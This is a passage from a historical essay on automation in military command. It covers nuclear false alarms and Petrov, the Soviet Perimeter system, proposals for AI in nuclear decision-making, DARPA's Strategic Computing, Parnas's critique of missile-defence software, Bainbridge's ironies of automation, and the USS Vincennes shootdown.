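Someone also woke Brzezinski in the night to report an attack by 250 missiles, later corrected to 2,200. According to Robert Gates, then a White House aide, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Gates placed this in November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of night and the rising missile count.

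### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer reported an American missile with the highest level of confidence. It then reported four more. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) records his memory of being unable to move, as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan".

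Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. His centre looked for visual confirmation of the launches, and ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces.

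*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that the alarm Petrov handled came close to starting a nuclear war, though many accounts credit him with preventing one. Petrov could not launch anything. His superiors and the General Staff would also have assessed the alarm, and the Soviet leadership would then have had to approve a "preliminary command". This command connected the circuits that could carry a launch order, but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

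The evidence for these procedures comes largely from memoirs and interviews, since few Soviet documents are available. Nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done in that tense autumn. Petrov's decision still mattered because it stopped a false report from gaining credibility as it moved up the chain of command.

### What the alarms say about human judgement

People performed well in all these cases. They compared the alarm with other evidence and with what they expected a real attack to look like. They also coped with faults nobody had predicted, whereas the automatic check added after 3 June missed even a fault its designers had just seen.

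But much of the credit belongs to the independent sensors, since a computer could also have applied the rule that an alarm needs support from both satellites and radar. The officers did better mainly because they could question whether the display was reliable, which required access to the original sensor data and a few minutes to look at it.

The cases were also easier than some that might arise. Working radars showed nothing. Officers might have been less calm if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the false display, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this criticism of the official confidence in "human safeguards". Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a first strike, and he would have been wrong if the United States had chosen a small one.

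Frequent false alarms may also lead crews to ignore a real one, a risk that worried Brown. Hart and Goldwater found some confusion at the command posts on 3 June even after everyone knew the data were wrong. They asked whether the staff could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first.

### Soviet plans to automate command

Soviet scientists first applied their own version of the capacity argument to the economy. In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, warned that if planners kept working on paper, planning would need the entire adult population by about 1980. He reasoned that the work grows faster than the economy because each new product has to fit with many others. Doubling the number of products from 100 to 200, for example, roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

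Glushkov proposed a national computer network to do the planning. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full proposal, which the finance ministry opposed, and individual ministries built separate systems that often could not exchange data. Planning still did not take up the whole workforce, because planners grouped products together and left many details to ministries and factories. Changing the task in this way, which Glushkov had assumed was impossible, produced poor plans but kept the work within human limits.

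General V. V. Druzhinin and the engineer D. S. Kontorov applied similar ideas to war in *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972). They argued that modern combat left commanders too little time to process the available information by older methods. In their view, a computer could carry out much of the work of reaching a decision as a formal procedure, while the commander supplied the original idea and took responsibility for the result. Their proposal resembles Licklider's partnership between people and computers, but they were more confident that command could be turned into mathematics.

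The Soviet nuclear forces automated their command slowly. Podvig writes that in the 1960s Soviet leaders paid little attention to nuclear command procedures and sent orders through the ordinary military communications network. The rocket forces later acquired an automated system for passing orders and reports between headquarters and missile units. Many people still staffed it. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* mentions almost six thousand officers on duty at combat posts.

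The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. It had less warning than the United States because it had no radars far beyond its borders, and the satellites it added later did not significantly lengthen the time for a decision. American missiles were also not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. A high-level commission recommended absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived, a strategy that needed less warning. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

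That strategy became harder to maintain in the early 1980s. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe that could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The Soviet Union began preparing to be able to launch its own missiles during an attack, though normally only after the first explosions.

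The KGB, the Soviet security service, also used a computer model called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to tell leaders when they needed to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched the leadership's fears. The model turned this information into figures that seemed objective, and the figures increased those fears. A faster computer would not have fixed this, because the information going into it was biased.

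### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup command system often called the Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate if an attack left no one to give the order. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, helped to perfect the system, which went on combat duty in 1985.

Perimeter did not watch for missiles and fire back on its own. In the usual account, it worked in this order:

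1. In a crisis, the leadership activated it in advance through the preliminary command.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found them, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If contact had been lost and no order to stop arrived within a set time, reported as between 15 minutes and an hour, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
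5. The officers could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the surviving missiles.

The main dispute is over the fourth and fifth steps. Some former Soviet officials described a fully automatic version, others said designers had studied one but never put it into service, and several confirmed that some form of Perimeter was active without making clear how automatic it was. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period and disclosed to the enemy. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. How much freedom the officers in the bunker had is still unknown.

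Perimeter could make a leader less likely to launch on a warning that may be false. If he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can order retaliation. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, L how bad he thinks it would be to die before ordering retaliation, and W how bad he thinks it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once seems better to him only if p is greater than W/(W + L). If L and W are equal, he launches when he thinks an attack is more than 50% likely. If Perimeter makes retaliation almost certain and so reduces L to a tenth of W, the threshold rises to 91%.

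Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter's purpose was to restrain their own leaders. This may explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, which would make no sense for a system meant to frighten the Americans. But in a crisis, a nuclear accident and a communications failure could together look like a successful attack on Moscow, leaving the final decision to a few officers with very little information. Blair was uneasy about this when he learned of the system.

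Klare wrote in 2020 that some analysts believe an improved version of the Soviet automated command system still operates. Russia's published doctrine has moved closer to launch on warning. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and in 2024 Russia extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may intend the wording to keep opponents uncertain, since the geography that made launch on warning risky for the Soviet Union has not changed.

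### The American proposal and the promise of human control

In 2019 the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart to Perimeter. They argued, in a passage Klare quotes, that "attack-time compression" might leave the existing command system too slow, and suggested an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" with responses chosen in advance. Klare suggests that hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at very high speed, might cut the time for assessing an attack to as little as five minutes.

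Perimeter allowed Soviet leaders to wait, because it acted only after it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A system built to respond before missiles landed would have to act on warning data before anyone could be sure that an attack was real. A false alarm like the one in November 1979 would then be much more dangerous.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the proposal that September, although he strongly supported military AI in general. The technical difficulty, according to Horowitz and colleagues, is that nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack, so a program cannot learn what reliably precedes one. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to retaliate. They also objected that machine learning was immature. That objection has weakened as AI has improved,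 but there is still no data from a real attack.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people usually cannot tell how an AI system reached its conclusion. In 1980, officers could check a false warning from the computer against the sensors, which had detected nothing. They might have no such simple check if a program combined thousands of weak signals into a single estimate of how likely an attack was.

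Horowitz and colleagues support some automation in this area, because software could sort data faster and give leaders more time to think. They suggest that warning displays should report what the sensor measured, so that Petrov's screen would have shown "flash" instead of "launch". They expect countries that fear losing their nuclear forces in a surprise attack to accept more risk from automation than countries with secure forces. China, for example, worries more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm.

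Governments have since promised to keep people in charge. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. That December, Congress said that AI must not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order. The Biden-Xi statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification. It also covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could let AI assess whether an attack was under way.

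The American procedure that Knight-Boyle described in September 2025 still requires a president to give the order. But she warns that time pressure could lead a president to give it before the ground radars report, skipping one of the checks that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

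## Strategic Computing and missile defence, 1983 to 1993

In 1983 the United States began two programmes that would have given computers a much larger part in fighting. Strategic Computing aimed to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason about a battle. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) aimed to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, in a battle that might be over before people could direct it.

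Strategic Computing came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the Pentagon. DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, published in October 1983, has a three-page chapter, "The Military Challenge", that combines the speed, volume and complexity versions of the capacity argument.

### The radar and the four aircraft

DARPA wrote that faster weapons with longer ranges had quickened the pace of battle, and that the armed forces had added computers at every level to pass on information and help with decisions. The United States also depended on computerised weapons to hold off larger forces. But DARPA said battles were becoming less predictable, and a computer with inflexible logic was of limited use in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

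DARPA took its example from a recent war that it did not name. One side had a radar that found and followed aircraft automatically. Its designers meant it to cope with any manoeuvre and to ignore decoys. The other side owned the same radar and worked out how to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and, as they came over the horizon, suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the centre of the group until it had lost all four.

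In a simplified case, the four aircraft turn north, south, east and west at 250 metres a second. After ten seconds each is 2.5 kilometres from the point where they separated, but their average position has not moved, so a radar that follows the average is pointing at empty sky.

The solution was simple in principle, but the crews in the field could not program it. After recognising the problem, engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown to the radar sites. This took several days, even as a crash programme.

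DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed more adaptable computers. The story only partly supports that conclusion. When the radar failed, people noticed, understood the problem and fixed it. The fix was delayed mainly because the people who saw the problem could not change the program. A more intelligent radar might have helped, but so might a manual tracking mode or programmers stationed near the front.

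DARPA's case for intelligent machines also depended on the claim that people could not make up for the computers' failures. It accepted that commanders would still rely on their staffs in unpredictable situations, but said those staffs were "often saturated with information". Crews of aircraft, tanks and ships, it said, had to absorb more and more data amid noise, vibration and violent manoeuvres, and existing computers presented it so badly that they might not be able to understand it and act in time. Headquarters had to consider more options against an enemy with better means of deception, and had become large and labour-intensive.

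The chapter gives no measurements of this saturation. It treats large headquarters only as a symptom of the problem and does not discuss reducing the number of reports or simplifying plans.

### Expert systems and the three applications

DARPA placed most hope in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying many "if-then" rules. For the radar, one rule might be "If one echo separates into several, start a new track for each." Programmers store the rules separately from the software that applies them, so in principle they can add one without rewriting the rest. DARPA expected this to make problems like the radar's easier to fix. It also expected users to be able to ask such a system to explain its advice.

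The plan proposed three applications, one for each of the main services.

| Application | Human limit | Work for the machine | Rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Danger to soldiers on reconnaissance | Plan a route, drive it, identify targets and report | About 6,500 for navigation |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Too much data and too many controls | Monitor the aircraft, do routine tasks, advise on tactics | Several thousand for basic flight systems alone |
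| Carrier battle management (Navy) | Too many uncertain options to compare in time | Estimate enemy intentions, test plans, write orders | About 20,000 |

The vehicle has the least to do with the capacity argument, since its main attraction was that no soldier had to be in it. DARPA imagined it travelling up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. Its navigation system would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing expert systems managed 50 to 100. Its vision system would need a computer at least 250 times as fast as the most powerful conventional ones, taking up no more than about 0.4 cubic metres.

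The pilot's associate was a direct response to overload. Pilots in combat faced dozens of switches and a stream of data on which their lives depended. The associate would take over routine work and watch for early signs of a fault. Each pilot would train their own, and might tell it in advance how to adjust the controls if the wing was damaged. It would also give novices advice from experienced pilots on their first day of combat. DARPA acknowledged that engineers had added equipment to the cockpit faster than they had learned to connect it to the pilot. Part of the overload was therefore a design fault, and a better cockpit might have reduced it without artificial intelligence. DARPA planned a good test of the associate, comparing pilots' combat performance with and without it on instrumented flight ranges.

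The carrier system was the most ambitious as an aid to command. It would work in this order:

1. It would display the positions of friendly and enemy forces, the weather and the state of electronic warfare.
2. It would list what the enemy might intend, in order of likelihood, with reasons.
3. It would propose courses of action and run a very fast simulation of each.
4. The commander would choose one.
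5. It would write and send out the operation plan, then compare events with the simulation to see whether the plan needed changing.
6. After each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules.

The commander makes the choice in step 4, so this is formally decision support. But the machine would already have interpreted the enemy's intentions and selected the options, and a commander short of time could not easily check either.

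DARPA estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It gave firm figures for three of them, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 | 16% |
| New computing technology | 26 | 50 | 83 | 54% |
| Equipment, networks and services | 16 | 27 | 36 | 27% |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3% |
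| **Total** | **50** | **95** | **150** | |

The applications received less than a sixth of the money because DARPA chose them partly to "pull" research forward by giving researchers hard problems. DARPA also hoped for large commercial benefits. The capacity argument so helped to justify a general programme of computer research, much of which would have been worth doing even if pilots and staffs had been coping well.

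### Doubts among the Pentagon's advisers

*Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by a Defense Science Board task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, called DARPA's choice of three test problems "absolutely right". But it warned that nobody knew exactly how to give a vehicle the vision it needed, let a pilot talk freely with a computer, or combine reports into a reliable picture of a changing battle.

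The task force used round numbers to illustrate the gap between laboratory and battlefield. A demonstration might use 10,000 items of data and 100 rules, and take a day to answer. A life-or-death decision might involve 10 million items and 10,000 rules, and need an answer in one second. Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to write, because a specialist had to interview an expert and turn the answers into code. At that price, the carrier system's 20,000 rules would cost $20 million.

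Members disagreed about how quickly the technology would arrive, and several wrote signed appendices. John Cushman, a retired Army general, pointed out that the Army had made a film in 1961 about a computerised field headquarters then under development. More than twenty years later, commanders had few of the aids it described. He named two successes in automating command, the SAGE air-defence network and a new system aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. In both cases, engineers had worked closely with users and improved the equipment gradually.

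Cushman also saw a basic difficulty with expert systems for battle management. An expert system copies an expert, but in modern warfare on this scale "there are no real experts because there has been no experience". He wanted the armed forces to create experts through realistic simulation and then turn their knowledge into rules. These people would be experts only in the simulation. Wiener saw the same weakness in training machines on war games.

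Robert Everett, one of SAGE's designers, and James Croke made a stronger case for automation in electronic warfare. They cited an estimate that 5,000 radio signals a second might switch on or off in a single range of tactical frequencies. No practical number of listeners could sort that many signals. Much of the sorting called for very fast conventional computing, but Everett and Croke thought expert systems might help staff decide which enemy signals to jam without disrupting their own side's radios.

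Another appendix, on aircraft, shows how the armed forces could overload crews by making them smaller. Navy crews were struggling with a growing volume of information, while designers were under pressure to reduce the number of operators on board. The Army wanted a new helicopter with a crew of one or two. If two people split 60 messages a minute evenly, removing one doubles the other's load, even though the battle has not changed. There can be good reasons for a smaller crew, such as a lighter aircraft and fewer lives at risk, but the overload is partly a result of that choice.

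Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist known for his work on why large software projects run late, proposed an alternative he called "heretical". He thought the Pentagon would gain most from widely issuing cheap, powerful general-purpose microcomputers. Officers in the field were already scraping together money for personal computers and using them on their most troubling problems. Brooks argued that engineers could certainly build better microcomputers, while the planned breakthroughs in artificial intelligence were much less certain.

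### The problem with rules written in advance

The best-known public criticism came from Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed relying on computers for decisions about war. Their assessment appeared in a leading computing journal in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it. They observed that DARPA wanted computers to help make military decisions as well as do more calculation, and that it justified this by citing the speed and unpredictability of modern war.

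They replied that any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. If battles are truly unpredictable, nobody can write all the necessary rules beforehand. DARPA had given this unpredictability as its reason for building intelligent machines, but it was therefore also a reason to expect them to fail.

DARPA's plan had given a partial answer, which was that people could change an expert system's rules quickly. That would improve on several days of reprogramming, but the machine still couldn't cope on its own, because somebody would have to notice the new tactic and work out the right response. DARPA also expected some systems to learn from experience, as in the last step of the carrier plan, but it admitted that work on combining information, in which it included learning, was at an early stage.

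A defender of the plan could add that one rule can cover many situations. The rule about separating echoes would work whether three aircraft split up or nine, at any height and in any weather. The checkers programs that worried Wiener chose sensible moves in positions that no programmer had seen. But checkers has fixed rules, and an enemy in war can introduce something that makes a general rule harmful. An opponent who knew about the echo rule might release hundreds of decoys so that the radar used up its capacity on false tracks.

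Experience also cast doubt on how easily people could change an expert system's rules. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) discussed the program that supporters of expert systems always cited as a practical success, which configured VAX computers. He had read that it was badly structured, poorly understood and hard to modify. One likely reason is that a new rule that solves one problem may conflict with an old one in some other situation, and a system with 6,500 rules has about 21 million pairs of rules.

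According to Computers and People, the critics believed that neither humans nor machines could be reliable in the situations DARPA described. On that view, handing the decision back to an overloaded officer would not solve the problem, and it would be better not to depend on such decisions at all.

### What Strategic Computing produced

In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) report that even people who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements, though most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. The official responsible reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that opponents would use a critical one against the agency.

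The autonomous land vehicle followed roads at a test site near Denver, at walking pace in 1985 and at about 20 km/h in 1987. Shadows on the road could cause errors, and the vehicle never came close to crossing open country at 60 km/h. The pilot's associate worked in simulators but did not enter service in fighter aircraft. The Navy work led to planning aids for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, including one that suggested replacements when a ship became unavailable.

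The clearest military success was in logistics. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American planners used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the movement of troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia. They could produce plans in hours that would have taken weeks by older methods, and DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid its entire investment in artificial intelligence.

DART dealt with a real limit on what human planners could handle, since changing one ship's departure could affect thousands of other items. But the task suited a computer much better than a battle did. Planners knew how much each ship and aircraft could carry, the enemy was not trying to deceive the scheduling software, and people could check a plan before anything moved. The retired Marine general Philip Shutler had suggested starting with this kind of work in his appendix to the Defense Science Board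 report. He proposed an assistant to help maintenance officers get the right parts, tools and people to the right place, and thought it might be one of the earliest and most valuable applications.

Strategic Computing had no clear end. Roland and Shiman call it a "disappearance", as DARPA's attention moved to supercomputers.

### The case for automatic missile defence

President Ronald Reagan announced his plan for missile defence in March 1983 and asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". DARPA treated this defence as an extreme case of its argument for automation. It said weapons would have to react so quickly that people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, even though the decisions would be highly complex and unpredictable.

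William Perry, who later became Secretary of Defense, and Duane Adams described a defence in three layers in an appendix to the Defense Science Board report. Weapons in space would attack missiles while their engines were still burning. A second layer, partly in space and partly on the ground, would attack the warheads as they coasted, and a third would protect important targets at the end of the flight. Hundreds of computers would have to share information and assign weapons.

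The first layer is the hardest for people to control, because the missiles' engines burn for only a few minutes. Suppose an enemy launches 1,000 missiles and the defence has three minutes to hit them. An officer who approved every shot would have 0.18 seconds for each missile, less time than people take to press a key on seeing a light. A hundred officers would have 18 seconds for each missile, but they would have to avoid choosing the same targets. The engines would also burn out before ground radars could confirm the attack, so the defence would have to fire on satellite data alone. Firing by mistake would be less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, although it might destroy a harmless space rocket.

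Perry and Adams concluded that the system must be able to work without human intervention once someone had switched it on. People would make their decisions beforehand, when they wrote the rules for opening fire and chose when to activate it. This is the speed version of the capacity argument in its most persuasive form. But it shows only that such a defence would need automation, not that anyone could build one that worked or that the country had to rely on one.

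Perry and Adams did not think the system's main tasks needed artificial intelligence, and they expected ordinary programs to track missiles and assign weapons faster. But they compared the software to the Great Wall of China and thought it might take as long to build with existing tools. The system would have to respond within seconds and work on the first attempt.

### Parnas's argument

Parnas had spent more than twenty years in software research and had helped develop programs for Navy aircraft. He joined a panel that advised the SDI office on computing for battle management, and resigned on 28 June 1985. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter on why nobody could trust the software. The New York Times (1985) reported that he did not object to developing weapons in general, and that he thought scientists had a duty to tell the president they had "no technological magic".

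Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a slightly heavier lorry crosses a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and work out what happens between them. In a program, changing one condition can produce completely different behaviour. A program that depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. Checking them all at a million tests a second would take nearly 13 days, and with 80 conditions it would take about 38 billion years. Programmers can reduce the problem by dividing software into small, separate parts, but Parnas did not expect any improvement in technology to remove the difference.

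He explained that ordinary software is still useful because people test it, use it and correct the mistakes they find. He argued that a missile defence would not allow this process.

**Unknown targets.** Programmers have to make assumptions about what a warhead looks like to a sensor and how it moves. The Soviet Union could conceal these characteristics of its warheads and decoys, or change them on the day of the attack. It could also destroy or jam parts of the defence, so the designers would not know which sensors, weapons and computers would still be working. Software designed to keep running after failures had succeeded only where engineers could predict the failures and had spare capacity. This premise did not depend on the programming methods of 1985, since better methods would not have revealed what the enemy was hiding.

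**No realistic test.** Even a small change to a military aircraft's software required extensive testing on the ground and then in flight, and faults still appeared in combat. Engineers could test a missile defence system's individual sensors and interceptors against practice missiles, but could not arrange a full Soviet attack with decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions. Faster computers have since made much larger simulations possible, but these include only the enemy tactics that their designers have thought of.

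Parnas argued that a missile attack would leave no time to repair the defence software. The armed forces often corrected other software in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and in Vietnam people wrote notes about faults on the walls of the trucks that held the computers. Parnas's premise depended partly on the methods of his day, because he assumed that human programmers would make the repairs. A computer that could find and correct its own faults in seconds would weaken the premise, though it would have to use each correction without a realistic test.

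Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program too large to test completely does what its specification requires. Parnas argued that no meaningful proof was possible for missile-defence software. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but in 2009 researchers completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines. His other objection, that nobody could write a trustworthy specification without knowing what the enemy would do, has lasted better. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, so a program proved correct could still shoot at decoys.

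Parnas did not think artificial intelligence would solve these problems. He distrusted expert systems because programmers built them by trial and error, adding a rule whenever the existing ones failed, so nobody could predict when the system would fail next. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If none could, a program would have no expert's rules to copy. Programs can now learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, but they would still need examples of Soviet decoys.

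He concluded that the United States could never be confident that the system would work. This is a weaker claim than saying it would certainly fail, but it was enough to defeat Reagan's goal of making enemy missiles obsolete, because a president who could not trust the defence would still have to treat those missiles as a threat.

### The replies

*Statement on SDI (1985)*, a reply found in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, denied that computer science had found any inherent limit on the reliability of software. It also answered another critic, Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million or more correct lines of code, by pointing to AT&T's telephone switching software, which had nearly 50 million lines and worked well. It argued that success depended on a clear plan, good management, enough money and basic technical feasibility,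 and that engineers had not fully explored what mathematical methods and simulation could do. It accused the critics of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to support a political cause.

This answers Ralston well, because it shows that very large programs can be dependable without being perfect. It is less effective against Parnas, because telephone engineers could watch their software handle real calls every day and fix what went wrong, and callers were not trying to make it fail. The reply did address the difficulty of testing, but only by citing methods that nobody had yet shown to be useful for this purpose.

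Another answer was to change the design. The panel that Parnas had left concluded later in 1985 that the software was feasible if the parts of the defence did not depend on close central coordination. This is van Creveld's option of redesign, applied to software. If each group of weapons worked largely on its own, its program could be smaller and engineers could test it separately. A fault in one group would also be less likely to disable the others. The disadvantage is that two groups might waste shots on the same missile. An unexpected decoy could also still deceive every group if they all used the same software.

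Myers (1989), in *Software pivotal to strategic defense*, reports that speakers at a 1988 conference on the programme's software mainly stressed the need for a well-conceived architecture and for simulations on the scale of a whole battle.

Supporters could also accept a less ambitious goal. If a defence stopped 90% of an attack by 1,000 warheads, the 100 that got through would still cause a catastrophe. But an enemy planning to destroy American missiles in their silos could no longer be sure of success, and that might be enough to deter it. Parnas's argument is much weaker against this kind of defence, which would not need to be trustworthy enough to replace nuclear deterrence. Both sides would still have to guess how well the defence worked.

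The United States never built the system, and in 1993 the government turned to more limited missile defences, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. That does not settle whether Parnas was right about the software. Perry and Adams had expected the weapons, the sensors, the enemy's countermeasures and the cost to be the decisive obstacles.

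## Vincennes, Patriot and what automation does to operators, 1983 to 2017

In the early 1980s the United States also put two highly automated air defence systems into service, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both later shot down aircraft that posed no threat, although in each case someone had the authority to prevent it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already explained why such authority might be of little use. Writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, she observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including emergencies that nobody foresaw.

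Operators then lose the practice they need for those emergencies. They usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but the lack of practice has left them less skilled. They also lack a current picture of events. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly cannot do this. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

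Between emergencies, the operator is supposed to watch the machine. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer has the job because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

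The sociologist Charles Perrow added a second problem in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In some systems, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In some, events also follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in, which Perrow called tight coupling. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone does their job. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds new interactions. Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres have both properties and very few accidents, which suggests that a good organisation can do a lot to prevent them.

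The last step of the capacity argument assumes that the work left to people will be no harder than before. Bainbridge's argument implies that it will be harder, and Perrow's implies that the machine will bring new ways to fail. We should therefore compare the old crew with the new crew and its machine, in rare emergencies as well as routine operation. The automated system may still perform better. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not exist.

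### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday.

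Aegis recorded its radar data and many of its operators' button presses, so investigators could compare those records with people's accounts. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and comments by two senior officers. Much of it concerns "identification friend or foe", in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's equipment replies with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent the same Mode III code throughout its flight.

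| Time (GMT) | Distance | Altitude in Aegis | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Taking off | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 81 km | 2,500 ft | Checked the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 74 km | 4,000 ft | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 ft | Reported a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 52 km | 7,000 ft | Told the task force commander they would fire at 37 km unless it turned away |
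| 06:52 | 37 km | 10,000 ft | Held fire and kept sending warnings |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,230 ft | Reported that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | Launched two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing, and killed all 290 people aboard.

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointing at the boats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles. At 06:51 an officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

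The F-14 report probably came from a quirk of the equipment. When the identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his screen, the equipment aimed his query at the area around the airport. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the query stayed on that area until he moved it by hand, and he didn't do so for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. Aegis itself never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

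The altitude error is harder to explain. The ship's large screens showed an aircraft's position and speed but not its current altitude, which operators had to read from a small display at their own console. In the last minute or so, the crew member responsible for passing on tactical information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct figure on a display in front of him but did not look at it. He said of the men making the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

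### Stress or bad design?

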